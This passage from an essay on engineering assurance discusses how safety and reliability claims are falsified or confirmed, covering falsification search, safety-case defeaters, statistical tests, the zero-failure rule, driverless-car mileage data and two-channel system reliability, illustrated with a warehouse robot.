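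Herley gives the real example of using a different random password for every account, which is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each must remember 4,000 bits, plus about 525 more for which password belongs to which account. This is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. The requirements are also hard to rank because they rest on assumptions that nobody can test. In one survey, 231 security experts differed greatly on how important different pieces of advice were.

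Saying "this improves security" instead of "this is necessary" does not by itself make the claim refutable. Unless a ship sinks, its passengers have the same voyage with or without lifeboats, so equal outcomes don't refute the claim that lifeboats make a ship safer. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, shipwrecks could refute the claim that more people survive a sinking if the ship has lifeboats. Similarly, a manufacturer could claim that its bumper reduces damage to goods in collisions below half a metre per second. If damage in such collisions is the same with and without the bumper, the claim is wrong.

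It also helps to test the reason people give for a measure. Since the late 1970s, security experts had recommended digits and special characters because they assumed these would push users towards random-looking passwords. Sites stored the passwords in scrambled form, so for decades hardly anyone could check. When researchers finally did, according to Herley and van Oorschot, they found that the rules did not have the predicted effect. Other researchers found that after a forced change, people often chose a new password that was easy to guess from the old one. Both findings take away the reason for believing "you must do this to be secure", although neither refutes the claim itself.

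Engineers could object that they test claims of necessity all the time. Once they specify the goal, they can easily check whether a system without the supposedly necessary measure achieves it. Suppose a robot has to stop within 2 metres from full speed, and the claim is that this requires braking at 2 metres per second squared or more. A robot that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and stops after 1.73 metres refutes the claim. Similarly, if a password has to survive 10¹⁴ guesses by a particular cracking program, a letters-only password that does so refutes the claim that digits are necessary for that goal.

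Herley accepts this but answers that the doubt now applies to the goal. No observation can refute the claim that a password has to survive 10¹⁴ guesses to avoid harm, because that is again a claim about everything in *Y*. Both sides seem right, and how much Herley's answer matters depends on where the goal comes from. Stopping within sensor range is a reasonable goal for nearly any robot, so the objection holds for most rules about brakes. It gives little support to a rule whose only justification is that robots without the measure aren't safe. Adding a time limit can also make a claim refutable. For example, a careful owner could refute the claim that "a robot without a bumper will damage something within five years."

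### Searching for counterexamples

Waiting for accidents is slow and people get hurt, so falsification tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo look for counterexamples in simulation. They need a requirement, a simulator and a range for each input. They compute how far each run was from violating the requirement at each moment and keep the smallest value as the run's score, which is negative if the run violated the requirement.

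For one stop of the robot, the score is the gap that remains when it comes to rest:

$$\text{margin} = d - 0.2v - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here *d* is the distance at which the sensor detects the obstacle, *v* is the speed at that moment and *b* is the braking rate. If the margin is negative, its size is the extra distance the robot would have needed. At *v* = 2 and *d* = 2 the margin is 1.6 − 2/*b*, which is negative when *b* is below 1.25.

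A margin often indicates where to search next, which a bare pass cannot do. Suppose the tool tries braking rates of 2 and 1.6 and gets margins of 0.6 and 0.35 metres. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at a braking rate of about 1.04. Simulating that rate gives a margin of −0.32 metres, so the tool has found a collision on its third run. Random sampling between 0.5 and 10 would need about thirteen runs on average. The difference becomes much larger with dozens of inputs.

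The collision in this example lies outside the assumptions, since the engineer assumed that the brakes always decelerate the robot at 2 m/s² or more. Within the assumptions, the lowest margin the tool can find is 0.6 metres. Searching outside them is still useful because it shows how badly an assumption can fail before anyone gets hurt, and which failures are dangerous together. A deceleration of 1.5 m/s² leaves a margin of 0.27 metres, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds leaves 0.4 metres, and a sensor range of 1.9 metres leaves 0.5 metres. If all three happen at once, the margin is −0.03 metres and the robot touches the pallet.

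These tools do badly when the score changes abruptly. If a program divides by zero for exactly one input, runs on nearby inputs may look normal. Böhme mentions such a fault in Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. Years of testing with automatically generated inputs had missed a division by zero in a single line, which a careful manual audit then found. A glass door may pose a similar problem, because the sensor either detects it or doesn't.

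A violation in simulation may reflect an error in the simulator rather than a fault in the robot, which is another instance of Duhem's problem. A tester who finds one should try to reproduce it with the real robot, preferably using a cardboard pallet to limit damage.

### What an unsuccessful search supports

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a system is safe. Kang and Kim showed that any search with a stopping rule misses infinitely many unsafe programs. But some of these searches are much better evidence of safety than others. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, as summarised by Herley and van Oorschot, calls a test *severe* if a false claim would probably fail it. A million simulated runs down an empty aisle are not a severe test of the claim that a robot never hits anything, because almost any robot would pass.

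How severe a test is also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its robot never collides and never tips over, then drives an unloaded robot towards obstacles in every way it can think of. That may be a severe test of whether the robot collides, but it hardly tests whether the robot tips over, because a robot that tips over under a tall load would also have passed.

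Testers can estimate how severe their search is by planting faults. They take a controller, break it in a hundred different ways, such as letting it set off before the aisle is clear, and count how many of the broken versions the search catches. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend a way of weighing evidence that fits this well. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Call these two probabilities *t* and *f*. One measure that they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

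$$\frac{t - f}{t + f}$$

Here the evidence is that the search found nothing. A search without false alarms always finds nothing in a safe controller, so *t* is 1. If the search catches 95 of the 100 planted faults, we might put *f* at 0.05, and the measure is about 0.9. If it catches only 10, the measure is about 0.05, and finding nothing is almost no evidence that the controller is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against calculating numbers and prefer labels such as "low" and "high". Their advice suits this case because planted faults are the ones somebody thought of, and the faults that remain in a real controller may be harder to find.

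### Defeaters in safety cases

A safety case contains many claims besides the main one, and each can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt the argument a *defeater*, and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log entry showing that the robot touched a shelf. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is inadequate, though the claim may still be true. For example, the engineers may have measured the braking rate on a test track with a rougher floor than the warehouse's.

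Their own example concerns random tests of a program, which need an *oracle*, some means of deciding whether each output is correct. Suppose the evidence that the oracle works is that engineers checked it thoroughly against the program's previous version. If the requirements have changed since that version, the check doesn't show whether the oracle is right about the changed requirements, because an oracle that was wrong about them would have passed just as easily.

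Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of a safety case to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. For example, an engineer who has dealt with a robot's collisions, falls and spilled loads must also claim that these are all the hazards before concluding that the robot is safe. Writing this claim down lets critics challenge it. If the engineer can't support it yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest inserting a placeholder that amounts to "something missing here", as a reminder.

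Engineers search for defeaters much as they search for hazards. They record each one and then either show that it is mistaken or change the system or the argument to deal with it. Someone can also write a *countercase*, a complete argument that the system is unsafe. This is partly to guard against confirmation bias, because people who spend a year arguing that a robot is safe tend to find their own argument convincing.

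Their standard for finishing requires the engineers to have dealt with or knowingly accepted every doubt they know of, and requires that no credible doubt remain that would change the conclusion. The second requirement is a universal claim about doubts, so the engineers can't establish it just by running out of objections. Running out of objections would be stronger evidence if the people looking for them had something to gain from finding one.

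### Improving the method after each failure

A manufacturer that repairs the robot after every crash improves the robot but may keep the same poor method of checking robots. Böhme proposes repairing both, with the method changed so that it would catch the most general version of the flaw it missed. Because every security tool will miss some flaws, Böhme recommends continuing to examine the missed ones and improve the tool. The idea comes partly from Lakatos. Looking for the most general version of a flaw has the same advantage over a growing list of exceptions as lemma-incorporation does.

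For systems that have been proved safe, Böhme sets out a loop of proof, attack and repair. After a successful attack, the developers first revise the assumptions, the required properties or the proof framework until the attack appears in the formal description as a violation by the *unchanged* system. Only then do they fix the system and prove it safe again. If the robot has hit a glass door, for example, the engineers first add glass to the model and confirm that the old proof now fails, and then fit a sensor that detects glass. If they had fitted the sensor first, the new proof might have succeeded whether or not the model could represent glass, and the next robot they designed might have had the same fault.

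The loop ends when nobody can find another attack, so its value depends on how hard people try. Böhme suggests offering a reward for successful attacks. If a company offers a large reward and nobody claims it, this is better evidence of security than if nobody reports an attack when there is no reward, because people had a reason to look. A system that hardly anyone uses may only appear secure because few people have a reason to attack it. Rewards work less well for physical accidents, because a forklift driver doesn't try to get hit by a robot. The manufacturer would have to hire people to try to make the robot crash before customers use it.

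Böhme's loop can also contribute to Herley's ratchet, because it has steps for adding required properties and removing false assumptions but none for removing a property that has become pointless. Developers could add such a step by recording which failure led to each requirement, then periodically dropping a requirement in simulation and rerunning the scenario that failed. If the robot now stops for the glass door without its special sensor, because an upgraded main sensor detects glass, the developers have tested whether the special sensor is necessary for a specific goal, and they can remove that sensor.

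## How a probabilistic claim is tested

A collision in a foreseen state refutes the universal claim about the warehouse robot, but it does not contradict the manufacturer's other claim, that the robot has at most one collision per million hours on average. A robot with exactly that rate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision in its first 1,000 hours, so a manufacturer that sells 5,000 of them should expect about five to have a collision that early. If one robot had ten collisions in a day, few people would still believe the claim, but even that would be possible, though extremely unlikely, if the claim were true.

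### Popper's difficulty

Popper held that observations must be able to refute a scientific theory. Probability statements, which are common in physics, were a problem for this view because no finite series of observations contradicts one. A fair coin, for example, can land heads a thousand times in a row. Physicists do reject probabilistic theories that fit the data badly, and Popper's explanation was that they have decided to treat highly improbable events as if they were impossible. He worried about how improbable an event must be to count, asking "Where are we to draw the line?" (quoted in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, 2022).

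An event's low probability under a hypothesis isn't enough to refute the hypothesis, because improbable events happen all the time. Any particular sequence of heads and tails in 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, yet every series of 100 tosses produces one. The tester therefore has to choose the refuting event in advance. The statistician Ronald Fisher and the philosopher Gillies proposed choosing an event that would be very improbable if the hypothesis were true, and rejecting the hypothesis if that event happens. Gillies wanted to connect probability statements with experience through falsifiability rather than through a definition of probability.

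Take the fleet of 500 robots that works two million hours a year. At the claimed rate it averages two collisions a year. If the collisions are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of six or more is

$$1 - e^{-2}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{2^k}{k!} \approx 0.017$$

A tester who agrees to reject the claim after six collisions in a year therefore has at most a 1.7 per cent chance of rejecting it if it is true. Testers commonly accept an error rate of up to 5 per cent. Rejecting after five collisions could raise the rate to 5.3 per cent, just above that limit.

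The statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that improbability alone does not determine which event should refute a claim. Suppose another tester rejects the claim if the fleet has *exactly* five collisions. The probability of that is at most 3.6 per cent if the claim is true, so this rule also meets the 5 per cent standard. But the tester would then reject the claim after five collisions and keep it after fifty. Neyman and Egon Pearson also required the refuting event to be as probable as possible if the claim is false, which eliminates rules like this one.

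The test can also make the opposite error, keeping a false claim. If the robots crash twice as often as claimed, the fleet has only a 21 per cent chance of reaching the six collisions in a year needed to reject the claim. At five times the claimed rate, the chance is 93 per cent. After ten years, the threshold for a 5 per cent error rate is 29 collisions, and a fleet that crashes twice as often as claimed has a 97 per cent chance of reaching it.

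More data can occasionally make a test less likely to detect a false claim. After 1.96 million hours, the threshold for a 5 per cent error rate is five collisions, and the test has a 36 per cent chance of catching robots that crash twice as often as claimed. Continuing to 2 million hours raises the threshold by a whole collision, to six, which reduces that chance to 21 per cent. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* describes the same defect in standard tests of proportions, where repeating a drug trial with more patients could reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. It proves that tests exist in which such drops are as small as desired.

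Gillies objected that Neyman and Pearson artificially restrict the alternatives to a hypothesis. The robots might crash too often all year, or only in winter, when people bring in snow on their boots. Counting collisions over the whole year is better for detecting a year-round excess, while counting only January's is better for detecting a winter one. Usually no single test is best against every alternative, so some arbitrariness remains in deciding when data have refuted a hypothesis. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* allows for this arbitrariness and examines which hypotheses data *can* refute. Several definitions of a good test, some stricter than others, identify the same hypotheses as refutable.

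### Which claims a sample can confirm

The answer comes from a theorem that Genin and Kelly proved for random samples. Each result in the pass-and-fail record discussed earlier ruled out some possibilities with certainty, but a random sample rules out much less. If *p* is the probability that the robot hits an obstacle it meets, a thousand avoided obstacles are compatible with every value of *p* below 1.

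Genin and Kelly therefore allow a small chance of error. They call a hypothesis verifiable from samples if, for any error rate *α* greater than zero, there is a method with these properties:

- If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the method accepts it is at most *α* at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the method accepts it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Under weak conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are again exactly the open sets and the refutable ones exactly the closed sets, now in a topology on probabilities. For trials like coin tosses, a set of values of *p* is open if, for each value in it, all sufficiently close values are in it too.

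The claim "*p* is below 0.001" is open. If *p* is 0.0009, for example, every value less than 0.0001 away also satisfies the claim. To confirm it, a tester can use the method in Genin and Kelly's proof and accept the claim once the observed failure rate is below 0.001 by a set margin. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly enough that the chance of ever wrongly accepting the claim stays below *α*. The tester can therefore check the result after every trial. With *α* at 5 per cent, this method takes about 18.5 million trials even if the robot never fails. A tester who fixes the number of trials in advance needs far fewer.

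"*p* = 0" is closed but not open, because there are values above zero arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a method has a 90 per cent chance of correctly concluding "*p* = 0" after 1,000 trials of a perfect robot. A robot with *p* = 10⁻⁹ will almost certainly pass the same 1,000 trials, so the method has nearly a 90 per cent chance of wrongly concluding "*p* = 0" about that robot. A larger sample doesn't help, because for any sample size there is a positive *p* small enough to produce the same error.

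| Claim about the failure probability | Can samples confirm it? | Can samples refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | No | Yes, one failure is enough |
| *p* is at most 0.001 | No | Yes, with a small chance of error |
| *p* is below 0.001 | Yes, with a small chance of error | No |
| *p* is greater than 0 | Yes, one failure is enough | No |

Manufacturers usually word their claims in the form "at most 0.001". The only difficulty in confirming such a claim is a robot whose *p* is exactly 0.001, because no test can distinguish it from one that is very slightly worse. *Confirming the Null* (2024) uses a more lenient criterion, which requires only that the hypothesis contain some open set. By that criterion, a claim that *p* lies in a range is confirmable, but a claim that it has one exact value is not. In practice, a manufacturer can instead confirm "below 0.001", which implies "at most 0.001".

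If a manufacturer weakens its claim from "never collides" to "collides less than once in a thousand obstacles", a test can no longer conclusively refute it, because any record of collisions could be bad luck. But a test can now confirm the claim with a known risk of error, which no test could do for "never collides".

"*p* = 0" is also weaker than "never", because an event with probability zero can still happen. Suppose a faulty robot fails to stop only when a pallet is *exactly* 1.5 metres away. If the distance varies continuously, the probability of exactly 1.5 metres is zero, but a pallet can still be there. A collision with that pallet would not contradict "*p* = 0", although a tester who rejects "*p* = 0" after any collision has zero probability of rejecting it wrongly. Real sensors round their readings, so this particular fault is unlikely to matter. A more practical problem arises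 if an engineer's operational profile assigns probability zero to moving forklifts, because *p* could then be zero even if the robot hits every forklift that crosses its path.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest way to confirm a low failure rate is to fix a number of trials and require that the robot pass them all. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below 5 per cent, the tester needs

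$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation 3/*p* works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For *p* = 0.001 the exact answer is 2,995 trials. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule for hours of continuous operation, and note that 99 per cent confidence requires 4.6/*p*.

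The manufacturer claimed at most one collision in 20 million obstacles, so to pass the test its robots need to avoid 60 million in a row. At 20 obstacles an hour, that takes three million hours, or a year and a half for the fleet of 500. A robot with exactly the claimed collision rate has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. At half the claimed rate, the chance is 22 per cent, and at a tenth it is 74 per cent. A manufacturer that expects to pass therefore needs a robot with a collision rate far below the one it claims.

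The tester can also decide in advance to allow one failure, but confirming that *p* is below 0.001 then takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. It would be a mistake to start with the shorter test and switch to the longer one if the robot fails once, because a robot with *p* = 0.001 would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

### What 95 per cent confidence means

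When a robot passes 2,995 trials, the tester can claim 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 0.001. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if the failure rate were greater than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This does not mean that the failure rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. The mistake is easy to make, and even Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95 per cent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement.

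Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 robot designs. Ten never fail, and the other 990 fail exactly once in 1,000 obstacles on average, just too often to meet the requirement. All ten good designs pass the test, and so do about 5 per cent of the others, or about 49. Only 17 per cent of the 59 designs that pass meet the requirement, although the laboratory can report 95 per cent confidence for each of them. If most of the designs had been good, nearly all of those that passed would meet the requirement. To calculate the chance that a claim is true, the tester also needs to know how likely it was before the test. Bayesian methods combine that probability with the test result.

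### One failure in a billion hours

Rushby derives aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour from official guidance that such failures should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of all the airplanes of a type. Suppose there are 100 airplanes of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10⁷ hours. If a hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, those 100 failures have to share the allowance:

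$$\frac{1}{10^7 \times 100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour for each failure}$$

The target is not very strict for a fleet of this size. If all 100 kinds of failure happened at exactly the allowed rate, the fleet would average one catastrophe in its lifetime, and a fleet of 1,000 would average ten.

Confirming the target by testing is still infeasible. The zero-failure rule requires three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. The whole fleet flies only ten million hours before it retires, so the test would require the lifetime flying hours of 300 such fleets.

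Rushby considers random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, which is low enough for some important systems. The computer system that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station originally had a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Confirming this with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers carried out a test of that size. The assessors had agreed that the other evidence supported only 10⁻³, but when they re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, they found that 10⁻³ was enough.

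For aircraft software, the standards instead require developers to meet a list of objectives for how they write and check it. DO-178B, the standard in force when Rushby wrote, listed 57 objectives for software whose failure could have "major" consequences, 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". The corresponding failure rates are roughly 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby asks why eight extra objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, and why one more should do so again. More checking probably improves software, but nobody has measured by how much.

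### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined the main ways to avoid such long tests. Its target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Waiting for one failure is a weak test, and the zero-failure rule would take three times as long.

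Running the tests faster than real time works for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to about 16 months. This doesn't work for a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second and needs most of that time to process them. The warehouse robot is a better candidate, because a simulator that takes a tenth of a second per obstacle could get through 60 million obstacles in about ten weeks. The result would depend on how well the simulator represents the warehouse.

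Programs usually become more reliable as programmers fix their faults, so another approach is to fit a curve to this improvement, called a "reliability growth model", and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six faults. According to the fitted curve, programmers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the quickest of the six programs, finding the last necessary fault would take 45,000 years.

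Littlewood explains that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In one military command system, the average time between failures increased from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. This less than fourfold improvement required almost twelve times as much total testing. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use.

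The latest repair may also have introduced a new fault, and the old failure data cannot rule that out. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the trials since the last repair. If the robot manufacturer's fleet has a collision after 2.9 million hours and the engineers fix the cause, the manufacturer would have to restart its count from zero.

Another proposal is for separate teams to write several versions of the program and for the system to use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on an execution, and the system fails if at least two are wrong. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second, even though each version needs only a test of manageable length.

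The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. They rejected it at the 99 per cent level because versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood, such results occur because programmers tend to make the same mistakes and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

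Better programmers might produce versions that fail independently, but no feasible test could show that they had. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and all of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. A tester who took this as evidence of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

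Littlewood agrees that writing several versions of its software makes a system more reliable, but points out that nobody knows by how much in a particular case. The limits apply only to what people can demonstrate before a system enters service. Some civil aircraft have since built up safety records that bear out the claims made for them in advance, although no test at the time could have confirmed those claims.

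### What the trials assume

The expression (1 − *p*)ⁿ multiplies together *n* copies of the same number, which is correct only if the system stays the same, the trials represent real use, and no trial's result affects another's. The tester must also notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and calculate a reliability level. They think this generally won't work because the records don't meet these conditions.

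Software with a maintenance mode illustrates why trials must be representative. A certain combination of inputs switches the software into this mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating records contain no such combination because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though the new inputs match the old ones in every other respect.

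The robot has the same problem with wet floors. Suppose it passes 2,995 trials on a dry floor, but 1 in 100 obstacles it meets in real use is on a wet floor, where it always crashes at full speed. The trials support a failure rate below 0.001 on dry floors, but the overall rate in real use is at least 0.01, ten times that bound.

Even a careful tester can overlook a relevant condition. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a developer who had deliberately avoided using GPS in a program and assured assessors that the program did not depend on it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

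Trials can also affect each other if the system keeps information from one run to the next. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts, to help generate random numbers, so one run can influence the next. Trials come much closer to being independent when the system returns to the same state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do. A tester who runs the robot through the same obstacle layout 2,995 times may learn little more than from running it once.

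If some failures go unrecorded, the bound on the failure probability must be divided by the fraction that are recorded. If the robot's log records only half of its collisions, 2,995 trials with no logged collision support a bound of 0.002 instead of 0.001. A robot is most likely to miss gentle bumps, which may be common.

A probabilistic claim therefore depends on assumptions, as a proof does. If the system, the operational profile and the logging are as assumed, the failure rate is below *p* with the stated confidence. The profile *Q* is part of a model of the warehouse, and no number of passed trials can show that next year's obstacles will resemble last year's. If the manager starts storing goods in clear film, the manufacturer may learn little about the new collision rate from the old record.

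Unlike a proof, testing in real use can reveal hazards that the designers didn't foresee. If forklifts are common where a robot works, any collisions with them will appear in the record, even if no one considered forklifts when designing the robot. But a situation that arises once in ten million hours will probably not occur in a test of three million hours, even if it always causes a crash.

### Driverless cars

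In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. As Zhao, Robu and colleagues recount, human drivers in the US had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles without a fatality}$$

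Google had presented Congress with a record of 1.4 million miles, about half a per cent of that distance, as evidence for its cars.

It is now feasible to drive that distance. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports about 183 crashes with injuries, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,024 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths instead of 58, a reduction of 95 per cent.

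This is very strong statistical evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than the human drivers in its comparison. If their true rate equalled the human rate, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be about 2 in 10²¹. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the comparison is fair. Waymo adjusts for the areas where its cars drive, and it increases the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. It doesn't correct for unreported serious crashes, and this probably favours the human drivers.

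The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, so at most about three crashes can have been fatal, not counting any that still lack a police report. If none were fatal, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of RAND's figure. If all three were, Waymo would need about 710 million miles to reach the same conclusion. RAND's figure is also a national average that includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

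A crash rate depends on the operational profile. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company could therefore cut its crash rate by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, without improving the cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) list the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads among the limits of Waymo's data. The figures are good evidence about those roads, but they cannot show how the cars would perform on a mountain road in Norway.

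The cars have also changed over time. Zhao and colleagues note that companies update their software during road testing, so the failure rate may not stay constant. They still regard a constant rate as a possible first approximation, for example if a separate safety system that doesn't change prevents most accidents. A stricter assessor would restart the mile count with each update. Waymo's cars covered roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, driving 275 million miles with one unchanged version would take about 16 months.

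Suppose several cars in a fleet like Waymo's drive into a closed construction zone and nobody is hurt. A claim that the cars never enter a closed construction zone would be false, but the number of injury crashes would not rise. Even ten such entries in 271.3 million miles would be only one per 27 million miles.

The rate per mile is a poor measure of this problem because most miles contain no construction closure. The number of entries per closure encountered would be more informative and could be high even if the rate per mile is tiny. The entries would probably not be independent, because if several cars run the same software and approach the same closure, whatever causes one to enter is likely to cause the others to enter too. Ten entries may therefore provide little more evidence than one. After the first entry, it would make sense to keep the whole fleet away from construction closures,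 because every car might make the same mistake at the next one.

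## How likely it is that a universal claim is true

No number of passed trials can confirm that the warehouse robot never hits an obstacle, and the proof that it never does depends on assumptions that may be false. But a manager deciding whether to switch the robot on can still ask how likely the universal claim is to be true. An answer such as "99 per cent" would be a different kind of probability from a collision rate.

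*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) separates uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. The next toss of a coin known to be fair is an example of uncertainty in the world, because studying the coin further won't help anyone predict it. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is uncertainty about the world, and tossing it a thousand times can reduce that uncertainty. With the robot, chance decides whether the next obstacle is a pallet or a glass door. But the braking program either has a fault or doesn't, and an engineer who studies it further may find out which.

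The probability of perfection is the probability that a system will never fail. Rushby calls a program correct if it meets its written requirements, but perfect only if those were also the right requirements. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job, using the same methods. The probability of imperfection is then the proportion of those programs that would eventually fail. Nobody knows this proportion, so an assessor has to form a belief about it from the evidence.

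### From "never" to a failure rate

A probability of perfection gives a limit on the failure rate. A system is either perfect or imperfect, so the probability that it fails on a random demand is

$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{perfect})\,P(\text{perfect}) + P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect})$$

A perfect system never fails, so the first term is zero. The second term cannot exceed *P*(imperfect), because the other factor is at most 1:

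$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect}) \le P(\text{imperfect})$$

Suppose an assessor puts the chance that the braking program is imperfect at 1 per cent, and expects an imperfect version to fail on one obstacle in 10,000. The probability of failure at the next obstacle is then one in a million. If the assessor cannot estimate how often an imperfect version would fail, that probability is still at most 1 per cent.

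A limit of 1 per cent per demand doesn't grow with use, because the probability that the program *ever* fails is also at most 1 per cent. Software that fails at aviation's target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about the same chance of failing at least once in ten million hours, the lifetime of Rushby's fleet of 100 airplanes. So an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the software is perfect can be just as sure that the fleet will never have a software failure. But if the software turns out to be imperfect, it might fail every week, which would be very unlikely at the target rate.

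Rushby uses this idea, which Littlewood introduced, to explain the lists of objectives for aircraft software. Meeting more objectives should make it more likely that the software has no faults, even if nobody knows how this affects the failure rate.

### Multiplying across two channels

The probability of imperfection is most useful when a simple system backs up a complex one. At Sizewell B, the computer system that shuts down the reactor has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was perfect, but Littlewood and Rushby think someone might have claimed, at least with some probability, that the hard-wired system was.

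Let *f* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. This gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{complex fails and simple is imperfect}) = f \times q$$

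The two probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a property of the whole design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If *f* is known to be 0.0001, learning that the simple channel has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that the complex channel will fail on this demand. With *q* at 0.001, the probability that both fail is at most 0.0001 × 0.001, or one in ten million.

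Two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied in this way, for the same reason that several versions of a program don't fail independently. Suppose the robot has two separate obstacle detectors, and 1 per cent of the obstacles it meets are glass doors. Each detector misses a tenth of the glass doors and nothing else, so each has a failure probability of 0.001. Multiplying these gives one in a million. But even if the two detectors miss glass doors independently of each other, the probability that both miss an obstacle is

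$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

This is a hundred times higher, because an obstacle that one detector misses is a glass door, which the other is also likely to miss. In general, the joint failure probability is the product of the two channels' failure probabilities plus a covariance term, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. To use the formula, an assessor would have to estimate that term as well.

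A second channel makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely, because either channel can shut down the reactor when nothing is wrong. Such a shutdown may only waste time for a robot, but it can be dangerous in some other systems, so Littlewood and Rushby calculate that risk separately.

### When beliefs about the channels are connected

The product *f* × *q* is a safe upper limit if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and a single discovery can change both beliefs. For example, if the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so become less confident in the simple channel too.

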